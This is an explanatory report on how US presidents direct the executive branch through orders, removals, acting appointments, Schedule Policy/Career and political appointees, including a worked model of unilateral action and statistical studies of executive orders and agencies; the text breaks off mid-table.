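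A directive cannot create power that neither the Constitution nor a statute provides. In the standard example, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held that no statute authorized the seizure and that the president had no power of his own to order it, and the mills went back to their owners. This is one reason modern orders tell officials to act consistently with applicable law. That phrase can keep a court from blocking an order, and Justice Sotomayor relied on it in 2025, but the official who receives the order must still work out what the law permits.

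The question is harder when Congress has given a power to a secretary and the president wants to decide how the secretary uses it. Elena Kagan, who had worked in Bill Clinton's White House, wrote the best-known defense of presidential direction, "Presidential Administration", in the Harvard Law Review in 2001. She described how Clinton told agencies in writing which regulations to develop and then announced the results as his own. She mostly approved. She argued, as Roberts did in *Slaughter* 25 years later, that presidential control shows voters who is responsible, and she added that presidents can make a slow bureaucracy act faster.

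Kagan argued that when a statute gives a power to a department secretary without saying more, courts should presume that Congress meant to let the president direct how the secretary uses it. Her reason was that Congress knows the president can dismiss the secretary. Congress can rule out presidential direction in the text, and Kagan thought that giving a power to an independent commission usually rules it out by implication.

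Two other law professors, Kevin Stack and Peter Strauss, made the main legal objection. Stack pointed out in 2006 that many statutes explicitly grant powers to the president, or to an official who must act with the president's approval. If Congress uses such language when it wants the president to decide, a statute that names only the secretary should be read as leaving the decision to the secretary. Strauss argued a year later that the president is an overseer of such decisions and not "the decider." On this view, a president may consult, pressure and ultimately dismiss the secretary, but may not make the decision. The distinction matters in practice because firing a cabinet member is public and politically damaging, and a secretary who believes the decision is legally theirs has more reason to refuse.

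Recent rulings give the objectors some indirect support. In the FEMA case, Illston faulted one set of officials for taking over decisions that belonged to another. In September 2025 another California judge, William Alsup, ruled against the personnel office for its role in the mass firing of probationary employees across the government. That ruling is now on appeal. Both decisions depended at least partly on which officials held the power. Neither involved a president personally telling a secretary how to use a power, so they do not settle the disagreement between Kagan and her critics.

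The *Slaughter* majority held that all power delegated to the executive branch is the president's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). That went further than Kagan, who had treated presidential direction as something Congress usually permits and can withhold.

Trump had already acted on the broader theory in February 2025, when Executive Order 14215 extended OMB's review of rules to independent commissions. The order also lets OMB's director set performance standards for the heads of these commissions and adjust how the commissions spend their money. It forbids executive branch employees from advancing a legal position for the United States that contradicts the president or the attorney general. It exempts the Federal Reserve's decisions on monetary policy. In June 2025, a judge dismissed an early challenge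 by Democratic Party committees because they had not shown that the order had harmed them.

*Slaughter* has probably made the order more secure, since the president can now immediately fire a commissioner who resists it. But the case concerned removal, and the Court did not decide whether commissioners who disagree with the president's reading of a statute must still vote in line with it.

A new president can revoke a directive on the first day, as Trump did with Biden's 2023 order on AI. Regulations last longer because once an agency has turned a directive into a formal rule, the next administration generally has to publish a proposal, take public comments and explain its reasons to change or repeal it. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency neglects these steps. In July 2026 a federal court in Massachusetts struck down a rule that moved decisions about union elections from career regional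 directors to political appointees. The unions had argued that the agency skipped public comment and failed to justify the change.

### Removal and acting officials

Presidents have long been able to dismiss cabinet secretaries and most other Senate-confirmed officials in the departments at will. The main exceptions were members of the independent commissions. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court let Congress protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal except for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a member of that commission, in March 2025. According to NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), the only reason she received was that her service did not fit the administration's priorities. On June 29, 2026, the Court upheld her dismissal 6–3 and overruled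 *Humphrey's Executor*.

The decision applies directly only to that commission, but dozens of others have similar protections against removal. The Congressional Research Service considers these protections precarious because the majority counted issuing binding rules, deciding cases and suing in the government's name as executive power. On the same day, the Court ruled against Trump in a case about a Federal Reserve governor. The Congressional Research Service reads that ruling as upholding the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition." *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) stresses the narrower point that the administration had not let the governor argue her case before firing her.

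Congress can no longer promise most commissioners a secure term, but it can still make commissions harder for a president to control. For example, it could require a supermajority vote. Many commissions reserve some seats for the opposition party, so at least one of those members would have to agree before the commission could act. This would slow decisions or prevent them.

The law is much less clear for officials below the top posts. Department heads appoint many inferior officers, who have some authority but work under a supervisor. Under an old rule, whoever appoints an official may also remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. The *Slaughter* majority did not decide whether a president may bypass the secretary and dismiss an inferior officer directly, or whether Congress may still protect these officers from removal. In dissent, Sotomayor predicted that lower courts would struggle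 with such questions.

The administration has dismissed immigration judges and other career employees in what are known in government as Article II firings, after the part of the Constitution that sets out the president's powers. It argues that these powers override the notice and appeal procedures in civil service law. In June, the federal appeals court that hears many civil service cases took the rare step of agreeing to consider the issue with all its judges, as Wagner (2026) reported in *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*. Judge Furman rejected the administration's argument in October, writing that accepting it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system," according to Wagner. On December 4, Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026) reported that another judge had let an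 immigration judge's challenge go ahead. Trial courts have so far been skeptical of the administration's argument, but the Supreme Court may be more receptive.

The Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 lets a president temporarily fill a Senate-confirmed post after its holder leaves. The deputy usually takes over, but the president may instead pick a Senate-confirmed official from elsewhere in the government or a senior employee of the same agency. An acting official can normally serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post is vacant when a new president takes office, and longer while a nomination is before the Senate. Lawyers disagree about whether the act applies when the president created the vacancy by firing someone.

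An acting official generally has the full powers of the post, so a president can start redirecting an agency before the Senate has voted on anyone. A new president can replace acting officials immediately. The limits on acting appointments do not apply to posts that do not need Senate approval, including the directorship of an office inside a bureau.

### Schedule F and Schedule Policy/Career

Career employees are harder to replace. By law, most of them must receive notice before they lose their jobs and can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body. The law makes an exception for positions of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making or policy-advocating character." For decades the government used this exception mainly for political appointees. In October 2020 Trump created Schedule F, which applied the exception to career officials whose work influences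 policy.

In 2021 Biden revoked the order that created Schedule F, before most agencies had submitted lists of posts. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a regulation that let employees appeal if they were moved into Schedule F or a similar category against their will. On January 20, 2025, Trump restored Schedule F by executive order and renamed it Schedule Policy/Career. OPM removed the 2024 regulation through a final rule that took effect on March 9, 2026, and Trump transferred the first posts that June.

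The administration seems to have designed the rule with lawsuits in mind. It makes the president, not the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), responsible for placing positions on the schedule. As the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains, courts can review whether an agency gave adequate reasons for a decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, but the president is not an agency under that law. An appeals court once struck down an OPM reclassification because OPM had not supported its reasons. The same claim may be harder to bring against a list the president signed.

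People on the list also can't take complaints about retaliation or political discrimination to the independent Office of Special Counsel, the usual route. OPM (2026) confirmed when it announced the rule that the bans on such treatment remain, but that employees' own agencies will enforce them. An employee who thinks a manager fired them for whistleblowing will therefore have to rely on that manager's agency. The employee also gets no severance pay if the agency gives poor performance or misconduct as its written reason for the firing.

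The government's main justification is that, in a democracy, an elected president must be able to remove subordinates who do the job badly. In the June order, the White House cited a finding that two-thirds of senior executives say their agencies rarely or never reassign or dismiss underperforming managers. Under the order, agencies must also set aside separate bonus money for good performers on the schedule. In its rule, OPM also argues that the Constitution gives Congress little power to shield officials with real policymaking authority from the president.

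Critics dispute both the legal reading and the likely effects. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress meant the exception to cover only political appointees, not nonpolitical career staff. Bednar adds that job protection is a kind of property, so due process requires notice and a hearing before the government can take it away. He also faults OPM for ignoring or misrepresenting many of the more than 40,000 public comments on the rule, 94 percent of which opposed it.

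The exception does not mention political appointees, which helps the government. It does, however, require a position to have a policymaking character, a phrase the Supreme Court has never defined. The phrase plausibly covers a division head who drafts regulations, but it is much harder to apply to a human resources manager or an epidemiologist, and the June list includes both. Courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, although nobody knows whether that change extends to a president's reading.

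The first transfer affected about 8,000 people, though the personnel office had estimated that the schedule could cover 50,000. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Order Makes It Easier to Fire Agency Staffers At Will* (2026) called the result more restrained than expected. Those affected hold about 4,800 listed positions, 97 percent of which are at or above the top grade of the general pay scale. OMB listed 137 positions, equal to about a quarter of its staff, while the Agriculture Department listed 81 in a workforce of more than 74,000. Bednar suspects that the administration chose senior managers first because they are the easiest to defend in court, and that a favorable ruling would lead to further transfers.

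No court had ruled on the merits by the autumn. In Washington, the government moved in August 2026 to dismiss one suit for lack of jurisdiction. Both sides were still filing papers in mid-November, and the challengers had won no relief, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Government Accountability Project v. United States Office of Personnel Management*. A parallel case in Maryland was also pending in October, according to the Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Trump*.

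In September 2026 a judge blocked a related measure, an essay question that asked job applicants to discuss a Trump executive order, ruling that it probably violated the First Amendment. AFGE, the union that brought the case, says OPM has replaced the question and told agencies to ignore answers to the old one. The union is also challenging a rule that would let OPM order the removal of employees it considers unsuitable and hear their appeals itself.

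A future president could take every post off the schedule with one order. Restoring the 2024 appeal right would take a new regulation, and the last reversal took nearly ten months from proposal to final rule. Neither step would give jobs back to people who had already lost them. Congress could restrict reclassification for longer by limiting it in law, as the proposed Saving the Civil Service Act would, or by refusing to fund it.

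The table compares the tools as they stood in late 2026.

| Tool | Legal basis | Speed | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganization plan | Expired in 1984 | Unavailable without a new law | – |
| Internal reorganization | Department head's general powers | Days to months | Easy on paper, but lost staff are slow to replace |
| New name for a statutory agency | Act of Congress | Months or years | Needs another act |
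| Secondary title, or new name for an office without a statute | Presidential or departmental order | Days | Easy |
| Directive | Constitution or an existing statute | Days | Easy, unless an agency has turned it into a rule |
| Removal of a Senate-confirmed official | Constitution, as read in *Slaughter* | Immediate | A new president can choose a replacement, usually with Senate consent |
| Acting official | Vacancies Reform Act of 1998 | Immediate, but time-limited | Easy |
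| Schedule Policy/Career | Civil service statutes, an OPM rule and executive orders | 16 months from first order to first transfers | Order easy, rule slower, dismissals hard |

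## Models and counts of executive orders and reorganized agencies

Even when a president has the legal authority to issue an order, Congress can repeal it, a court can strike it down, and the officials who receive it can delay carrying it out. Since the late 1990s, political scientists have studied how much these threats constrain presidents, using models of how the branches respond to each other and counts of orders and agencies.

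### Persuasion and the first move

Richard Neustadt, who had worked in Truman's White House, thought presidents achieved little by giving orders. In *Presidential Power* (1960) he quoted Truman's prediction of how Dwight Eisenhower, a career general, would find the job: "He'll sit here, and he'll say, 'Do this! Do that!' And nothing will happen." Neustadt called commands a "painful last resort." He argued that presidents depend on people with interests of their own, so the power of the office is mostly the power to persuade.

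Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argue that this view leaves out much of what presidents have done. Jefferson bought Louisiana, Franklin Roosevelt interned Japanese Americans and Truman desegregated the military, all by acting first and leaving others to object. The Constitution gives the president "the executive power" without defining it. Moe and Howell compare the Constitution to an incomplete contract, whose gaps the parties fill in as they go. Presidents are well placed to fill these gaps because they run the government from day to day and know more about it than Congress or the courts.

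*Power without Persuasion* (Howell, 2003) develops the idea at book length. To get a law passed, a president has to win over committees, party leaders and majorities in two chambers, whereas an order stands unless opponents overturn it. In the summer of 1998, for example, the Senate abandoned a major tobacco bill. Within days Bill Clinton restricted smoking in buildings that the executive branch owned or leased, and told agencies to monitor smoking among teenagers. These measures did far less than the bill would have done, but they did not require a vote in Congress.

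### A worked example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a policy can take any value from 0 to 100, and everyone prefers outcomes closer to their own position.

| Position | Who or what sits there |
|---|---|
| 40 | The senator with the deciding vote on ending a filibuster |
| 45 | Current policy |
| 50 | The median member of Congress, who decides a simple majority |
| 65 | The member with the deciding vote on overriding a veto |
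| 80 | The president |

Congress leaves the policy at 45. A majority would like to raise it to 50, and the president would sign the bill, but the senator at 40 already thinks 45 is too high and supports a filibuster. A bill to lower the policy would also fail, because the president would veto it and the member at 65 would vote to sustain the veto.

If the president can now set the policy by order, the president chooses 65. Most members of Congress dislike this, since the median member is now 15 points from the policy instead of 5. They could pass a bill to reverse the order, but the president would veto it. The member at 65 would not help override the veto, because the policy is now exactly what that member wants.

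The president would prefer 80 but could not keep the policy there. An order at 80 is 15 points too high for the member at 65, who would support any bill that brings the policy closer to 65, even one that lowers it to just above 50. Congress could then override the veto and set the policy at about 50, leaving the president worse off than with an order at 65. An order at 70 would also leave the president worse off, because Congress could lower the policy to about 60.

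Suppose also that existing law lets the president go only as far as 58. A court will strike down any order beyond that and restore the old policy of 45, so the president chooses 58 rather than 65. Congress cannot change this, because a veto would block any bill to lower the policy and a filibuster would block any bill to raise it. If the courts allowed anything up to 75, the president would still stop at 65 because of Congress.

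The example combines two models. The filibuster and veto positions come from Keith Krehbiel's work on gridlock, in which Congress moves first. According to Foster (2019), in *Intra-Party Competition and Presidential Unilateral Action*, Howell reversed that order by letting the president move first. Moe and Howell's earlier version had no filibuster and treated Congress as a single chamber.

In this version, presidents can also use orders defensively. If the policy started at 75, Congress could override a veto and lower it to about 55, and the president could then raise it to 65 by order. This is the least convincing part of the model, since a Congress that had just overridden a veto would probably write the law to prevent such an order. The Supreme Court ruled on a similar conflict in *Little v. Barreme* (1804). Congress had authorized the navy to seize ships sailing to French ports, but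 John Adams ordered it to seize ships sailing to or from them. Captain George Little seized a Danish ship leaving a French port. The Court held that the statute prevailed over the president's order and made the captain pay damages.

### Why Congress seldom reverses an order

In the model, Congress acts whenever enough members would gain from it. Moe and Howell think this assumption makes Congress look stronger than it is. Members are elected by their districts and states, so they judge an order by what it does there. A member whose voters like a civil rights order will defend it, even if it takes over a decision that belonged to Congress. All members would benefit from a stronger Congress, but few have much reason to spend time strengthening it.

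A bill to reverse an order must get through committees and both chambers, and the president can preserve the order by stopping the bill at any one of these stages. If the bill passes, the president can veto it, and Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

Congress controls funding, so it has more leverage over orders that need new money. Moe and Howell therefore expected presidents to prefer orders that cost little or that they could pay for with existing funds, and to issue bolder orders in foreign policy, where fewer organized groups of voters have something to lose.

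Moe and Howell called the Supreme Court a wild card and a bigger threat to presidents than Congress. But they expected judges mostly to side with presidents, because presidents appoint them and the executive branch carries out their rulings. They expected the same tendency, though weaker, in the lower courts. The Supreme Court's rulings on removal and on the 2025 layoffs fit this prediction, but trial judges' rulings against the administration over FEMA and the firing of probationary employees do not.

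### What the counts show

Presidents issued 10,203 executive orders between 1920 and 1998, or about 130 a year, by Howell's count. A raw total is a poor measure of power. Before the Second World War, presidents used orders for matters as small as exempting one employee from mandatory retirement. Even now, an order giving federal staff a day off counts the same as one that reclassifies 8,000 posts.

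Howell counted only significant orders, which he identified by whether the press covered them or Congress or the courts mentioned them. Most researchers compare periods of unified government, when the president's party controls both chambers, with periods of divided government, when it does not. Howell found that postwar presidents issued fewer orders when the other party controlled Congress, though journalists tend to assume they issue more.

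One explanation, based on his model, is that an opposition Congress probably has more members who would vote to override a veto, which leaves the president less room to change policy. If the member at 65 in the example were at 50 instead, the president could raise the policy only to 50. But a president facing a hostile Congress also has more reason to go around it, since bills are less likely to pass. The theory does not establish which effect is stronger.

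Bolton and Thrower (2015) argued in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* that the answer depends on how well equipped Congress is. In 1914, congressional committees had just over 300 staff in total, and Congress often borrowed experts from the agencies it was supposed to oversee. Laws written under those conditions tended to leave presidents a lot of discretion. By the mid-1940s, Congress had its own auditors and research service, and the government had to publish executive orders. A 1946 law then provided for professional committee staff, whose numbers nearly doubled by 1950. In the example, a better-staffed Congress can write laws that move the legal limit from, say, 75 to 58, and it has most reason to do so when it distrusts the president.

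To test this, they counted all non-ceremonial executive orders in each year from 1905 to 2013 and split the series at 1945. They used a negative binomial regression, a statistical model for counts that vary widely, and controlled for war, inflation, federal spending and differences between presidents. Before 1945, presidents issued 55 percent more orders a year under divided government than under unified government. From 1945 on, they issued 10 percent fewer under divided government.

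Bolton and Thrower then dropped the split and let the effect of divided government vary with the number of committee staff. By their estimates, a Congress with 300 committee staff would face roughly a third more orders under a president of the other party than under one of its own, and a Congress with 3,000 would face about a fifth fewer. The estimated effect is zero at around 1,100 staff. They found a similar pattern when they used spending on Congress instead of staff.

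The evidence for the early period is thinner than the 55 percent figure suggests. Only six of those 40 years had divided government, though the result held when Bolton and Thrower instead used the ideological distance between president and Congress, or the share of seats held by the president's party. Their counts exclude ceremonial orders but not routine personnel orders, which were common then. They also estimated most of the early staff figures from the nearest years with data. The modern result is small, and it loses statistical significance if the later period starts in 1946 instead of 1945. Still, it is plausible that a legislature needs resources as well as motive to restrain an executive, and *Legislative Constraints on Executive Unilateralism* (Barber et al., 2019) makes a similar argument about executives and legislatures more generally.

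A more serious problem is that presidents do not have to call an order an executive order. Barack Obama's program to protect immigrants who had arrived as children, among the most prominent unilateral actions of his presidency, was issued as a memorandum from the Department of Homeland Security. Kaufman and Rogowski examined 33,921 directives from 1946 to 2020, including memoranda, proclamations, land orders and agency directives, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism* (2023). They trained a text model on executive orders that earlier researchers had rated for importance, then used it to identify the most significant 18 percent of the directives.

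Before 1980, presidents issued more than 90 percent of their significant directives as executive orders or proclamations. Since then the share has been about 55 percent. Presidents were 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to choose these visible forms under divided government. Kaufman and Rogowski counted every type together and found that presidents issued about 25 percent more significant directives a year under divided government, mostly because they wrote more memoranda.

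| Researchers | What they counted | Period | Under divided government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Howell | Significant executive orders | Postwar | Fewer |
| Bolton and Thrower | Non-ceremonial executive orders | 1905–1944 | 55% more |
| Bolton and Thrower | Non-ceremonial executive orders | 1945–2013 | 10% fewer |
| Kaufman and Rogowski | Significant executive orders | 1946–2020 | No clear difference |
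| Kaufman and Rogowski | All significant directives | 1946–2020 | About 25% more |

The last row is probably the best guide to how often presidents act alone, because it covers the widest range of directives. But it relies on a computer program, trained mostly on executive orders, to identify which memoranda matter. Like the other studies, it cannot show that divided government causes the difference. The model is about how far an order moves policy, which none of these counts measures. Presidents facing a hostile Congress may issue more directives and achieve less with each one.

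Public opinion may restrain presidents where Congress cannot. In the Niskanen Center's *Do presidents have the power to act alone?* (2023), Dino Christenson argues that major unilateral actions are rare because Congress and the courts can turn the public against them. Rogowski, on the same program, stresses how often presidents act alone when less familiar kinds of directives are counted. Both can be right, since Christenson's claim is only about major actions.

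Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025 by the Federal Register's numbering, five more than in his entire first term. His party controlled both chambers, so avoiding a hostile Congress cannot be the main explanation. Howell's model would allow for many orders in a short time, because a president whose party controls Congress has little reason to fear a veto override. But it does not explain why other presidents with majorities in Congress issued far fewer.

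### Agencies that presidents create

Presidents can also act first by setting up an agency. Howell and Lewis (2002), in *Agencies by Presidential Design*, used the government's official manual to count 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995, excluding advisory commissions and research institutions. An agency counted as new only if both its name and its functions differed from those of any earlier agency. Congress created 180 of the 425 by law. The executive branch created the other 245, or 58 percent, by executive order, department order or reorganization plan.

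| | Act of Congress | Executive order | Department order | Reorganization plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies created | 180 | 43 | 172 | 30 |
| Headed by a board or commission | 45% | 42% | 5% | 20% |
| Fixed terms for appointees | 31% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Required qualifications for appointees | 41% | 26% | 2% | 13% |
| Required party balance | 12% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Average years lasted, up to 1997 | 17.6 | 8.8 | 12.1 | 18.6 |

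Howell and Lewis conclude that presidents design agencies so that they can control them. Agencies created by Congress differ most from those created by executive order in their use of fixed terms, which make appointees harder to dismiss. Congress used fixed terms in nearly a third of the agencies it created, while presidents and secretaries never used them in agencies they created by order. Presidents put many of their agencies under boards, but they could replace the members at any time. Fixed terms have probably mattered much less since *Slaughter*.

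The 58 percent figure overstates what presidents did personally. Department heads created 172 of the 245 agencies, and Congress could have blocked the 30 that came from reorganization plans. Presidents created only 43 by executive order, about a tenth of all agencies counted. Howell and Lewis include department orders because secretaries usually share the president's interest in control. That is reasonable for a major office, but a secretary may create a minor one without the president's knowledge. The AI Safety Institute came from a department order, the most common of the three routes.

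Presidents were more likely to create agencies by executive action when Congress was less able to legislate. Howell and Lewis measured that ability by how far members disagreed within each chamber and between the two. Moving from a fairly united Congress to a fairly divided one raised the probability that a new agency came from executive action by 10 or 18 percent, depending on the measure. Presidents were less likely to create agencies this way when the other party controlled Congress, perhaps because they doubted that their opponents would fund the agencies. The analysis excludes proposed agencies that were never created.

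A president who creates an agency before Congress acts can also make its funding hard to refuse. In 1960 Republicans rejected a proposal to study sending American volunteers abroad, calling it a "juvenile experiment." The next year John F. Kennedy created the Peace Corps by executive order and paid for it from discretionary funds. By the time Congress took up a bill to put it into law, the agency had 362 employees in Washington and 600 volunteers at work in eight countries. Members who still disliked the idea would have had to shut down a working program that had its own supporters.

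Cutting off money does not always settle a dispute. In 1986, during Ronald Reagan's presidency, Congress tried to defund the part of OMB that reviewed regulations, then relented in return for what it thought were concessions. When the conflict continued, George H. W. Bush moved the work to a council led by Vice President Dan Quayle. The House voted in 1992 to stop paying the council's staff, but the Senate restored the money after Bush threatened a veto.

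### How long agencies last

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, found that 62 percent of agencies created after 1946 had disappeared by 1997. The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* puts his count at 251 of 426, which is 59 percent. In 1976, Herbert Kaufman had found that only about 15 percent of the federal agencies he traced from 1923 were gone 50 years later, which gave some support to the common belief that government agencies never die.

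Political turnover was one of the main causes of termination. An agency's risk rose when its opponents gained power. One of the terminated agencies was the National Biological Service, which Clinton's interior secretary, Bruce Babbitt, had created by department order in 1993 to survey the country's plants and animals. Republicans won Congress in 1994 after promising to cut government, and three science agencies in the Interior Department were among their targets. In 1996 the service became a division of the US Geological Survey, and much of its work continued under another name. A termination rate of 62 percent therefore does not mean that the government stopped doing 62 percent of these agencies' work.

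Only Congress can abolish an agency created by law, so these agencies should outlast those created by executive order. The lifespans in the table roughly fit this, since agencies created by executive order lasted half as long on average. They also tended to be smaller and less prominent, which may be part of the reason. The averages count only the years through 1997, when many of the agencies still existed, so they understate how long agencies last.

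Politicians know that their opponents will eventually hold the presidency. *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (Lewis 2003) examines when and why they respond by insulating an agency from presidential control. Its subjects include the Federal Election Commission and the National Transportation Safety Board. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) examines the problems that insulation causes for later presidents. If insulated agencies survive longer than others, each new president inherits a government that is harder to direct than the last one. This would help explain why, in Moe's account, presidents so rarely find that the agencies they inherit suit them.

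### Orders inside the executive branch

The model treats an order as taking effect as soon as the president signs it. Howell acknowledges that orders often don't. Truman ordered the military to desegregate in 1948, and the services took years to do it. Early in his first term, Clinton threatened to lift the ban on gay people in the military on his own, but he met fierce opposition from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers. Howell's book is about how presidents make policy, and he agrees with Neustadt that they still need persuasion to get it carried out.

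In *By Executive Order* (2021), Rudalevige argues that presidents also need persuasion before they sign orders, which he describes as the product of bargaining inside the executive branch. Agencies draft many of the orders, and other agencies comment and object as drafts circulate. An agency may want an order because it settles a dispute with another department or gives the president's backing to something the agency already planned to do. Belco and Rottinghaus similarly argue in *The Dual Executive* that presidents who issue orders are not always acting as commanders.

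Presidents can issue executive orders without a vote in Congress, but Rudalevige found 237 proposed orders from between 1945 and 2001 that no president issued. According to Kaufman and Rogowski, about 18 percent of these later came out in another form, such as a memorandum. Some of the others were probably bad ideas. But counts of signed orders leave out all the drafts that agencies or White House lawyers stopped, so they make presidents look less constrained than they are.

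Agencies still have to act after a president signs an executive order. Joshua Kennedy's 2015 article, which takes its title from Truman's "Do this! Do that!", examines how they respond. It treats compliance as something that varies and needs explaining, whereas most earlier work on unilateral action had assumed it. Rudalevige's findings make compliance harder to interpret, because an agency's prompt obedience to an order it wrote itself is weak evidence of the president's power over it. Orders that an agency opposed but carried out anyway are better evidence of that power.

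## Statistical and survey studies of political appointees

A president who doubts that an agency will carry out an order can put someone more willing in charge of it. David Lewis, a political scientist at Vanderbilt University, has studied when presidents do this and what happens to the agencies afterwards. In *The Politics of Presidential Appointments* (2008), he accepted Moe's argument that presidents want control but gave more weight to two other concerns. Presidents worry that an agency will fail, which limits how many appointees they want there. They also need jobs for supporters, whether or not those jobs increase their control.

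### Control, competence and patronage

Invented figures can illustrate the trade-off between control and competence. Suppose a president rates potential agency chiefs by multiplying their alignment with the president's aims by their competence, each scored from 0 to 1. A career official who half agrees with the president but runs the agency very well rates 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. A loyalist who knows the agency less well rates 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the president appoints the loyalist.

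If the work is so technical that the loyalist's competence falls to 0.4, the loyalist is worth 0.36, and the president does better with the career official. The two are worth the same when the loyalist's competence is 0.5. The president also has little to gain from a loyalist in an agency that already shares the president's views, because a career official there might have an alignment of 0.8 and be worth 0.72.

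*Presidential Appointments and Personnel* (Lewis 2011) restates the book's prediction that presidents add appointees mostly to agencies that disagree with them and whose performance will suffer least.

Because the formula multiplies the two qualities, a perfectly loyal chief with no competence is worth nothing. Lewis (2009) similarly argues in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* that if appointments weaken an agency too much, the president may end up with less control over it, because the agency will make mistakes whatever its orders are. Its staff also have less reason to obey if they expect to be blamed either way.

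An appointee's alignment with the president is hard to judge from a single number. Bertelli and Feldmann argued in 2007 that an appointee can often move an agency only part of the way toward the appointee's views. A conservative president might therefore choose someone even more conservative to run a liberal agency, expecting the agency to end up near the president's position.

When presidents use appointments for patronage, they start with a person and look for a suitable position, whereas they start with the position when they appoint people to control policy. John F. Kennedy had one group of aides, under his brother, to place supporters and another, under Sargent Shriver, to find people who could run agencies. By Bill Clinton's time the White House had an Office of Priority Placement to place supporters.

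Many people who want patronage jobs are young and have worked mainly for a campaign, a state party or a member of Congress. They want posts that will help them rise in the party, and their experience usually suits agencies whose work is close to the party's concerns. Under a Democratic president, for example, someone from a labor union fits more easily at the Labor Department than at the Treasury. Lewis therefore expects patronage appointees to cluster in agencies that already agree with the president, and he expects the opposite for policy appointees. Personnel officials also try to put patronage appointees where they can do little damage to the president's agenda.

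Presidents often put political appointees in an agency even when they expect it to perform worse as a result. In 2004 George W. Bush put Porter Goss in charge of the CIA. Goss brought in political aides from Congress, and about 20 senior career managers left. Members of Congress who shared the administration's views generally thought control of the agency was worth the loss, while the administration's opponents did not.

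The harm from political appointments can also be delayed. A talented appointee may improve an agency for a few years, but career managers who have lost their chance of promotion gradually leave, and the next appointee may be mediocre. Politicians also tend to treat agreement as a kind of competence. Lyn Nofziger, an aide to Ronald Reagan, said that "anyone who supported Reagan is competent."

The political scientist Robert Maranto has argued that the United States should consider returning to a government staffed entirely by appointees. He reasons that presidents would take care to hire and keep good people because they suffer when agencies fail. This argument is weakened by the fact that the president who causes a failure is not always the one who suffers from it.

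### Where presidents add appointees

In a book, Lewis tracked the number of political appointees from 1960 to 2004. *Staffing Up*, Hult's review of the book, puts the number at fewer than 2,000 when Kennedy took office and 3,435 at its peak in 1980. The total fell under Clinton. Under George W. Bush the number of noncareer executives and Schedule C appointees rose again, especially in the Commerce, Education and Labor departments.

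The 1980 record may have been broken. Added to the noncareer executives and Schedule C appointees serving in July 2026, about 500 Senate-confirmed officials would be enough to pass it.

Presidents have also become better at choosing appointees. Harry Truman was the first president to have an aide working only on personnel. Richard Nixon had nearly 30, and the personnel office now often has more than 100 people during a transition. The posts presidents most want to control include what one personnel official called the "choke points" of government, such as budget offices and general counsels' offices.

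Lewis wanted to test whether presidents target agencies that disagree with them, so he needed a measure of each agency's leanings that was not inferred from the appointments. In 2005 he and a colleague sent a list of 82 agencies to 37 academics, journalists and think-tank experts, and asked whether law, practice, culture or tradition gave each agency's policy views a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither. Twenty-three replied. Lewis and his colleague combined the answers statistically, allowing for differences in expertise and in what each person meant by liberal or conservative.

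The table shows what happened between 2000, Clinton's last year, and 2004, the end of George W. Bush's first term.

| Agency's leaning | Change in appointees' share of managers | Change in average number of appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | +6 percentage points | +1.0 |
| Moderate | +1 percentage point | +0.8 |
| Conservative | +2 percentage points | +0.3 |

The increase in liberal agencies fits the idea that presidents use appointees to control agencies. The number of Bush's Senate-confirmed appointees also rose most in liberal agencies and fell in conservative ones. Schedule C appointments, the easiest to use as rewards, grew by about the same amount in both groups, which suggests that patronage also played a part. But each group contained few agencies, and Lewis warns that the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

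The book's wider analysis is better evidence, since it covers presidents of both parties. The number of appointees increased more in liberal agencies under conservative presidents and in conservative agencies under liberal ones. The total number rose most after the presidency changed parties. It also rose when one party held both the White House and Congress, because members of Congress then tend to like what the appointees will do and can get jobs for their own supporters. These findings fit Moe's claim that presidents of both parties behave alike, though they politicize different agencies.

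The most politicized agencies included the Small Business Administration and the departments of Education, Labor, and Housing and Urban Development. NASA and the Social Security Administration were among the least politicized. Lewis found in *Where do Presidents Politicize?* that presidents are less likely to politicize agencies with complex or technical work, and more likely to politicize those central to their agenda. These two findings lead to opposite predictions for a technical office whose work suddenly matters to a president, as AI testing now does.

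### Grading programs run by appointees and career officials

The Pendleton Act of 1883 created the federal merit system, which initially covered about a tenth of federal jobs. The act's supporters believed that career officials would run programs better than political appointees. *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (Lewis 2007) checks this belief using the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which George W. Bush's budget office developed to grade federal programs.

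OMB examiners and agency officials together answered 25 to 30 yes-or-no questions about each program. An agency that disagreed with an examiner could appeal to more senior OMB officials. The answers gave each program a score from 0 to 100 in each of four areas, and OMB combined these scores into a weighted total. Half of the total depended on whether the program met its goals and did well in other evaluations.

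Lewis identified the 245 chiefs of the bureaus that ran 614 graded programs. About a quarter of them were career officials. The chiefs' average scores were as follows.

| Area | Weight | Career chief | Senate-confirmed appointee | Noncareer senior executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
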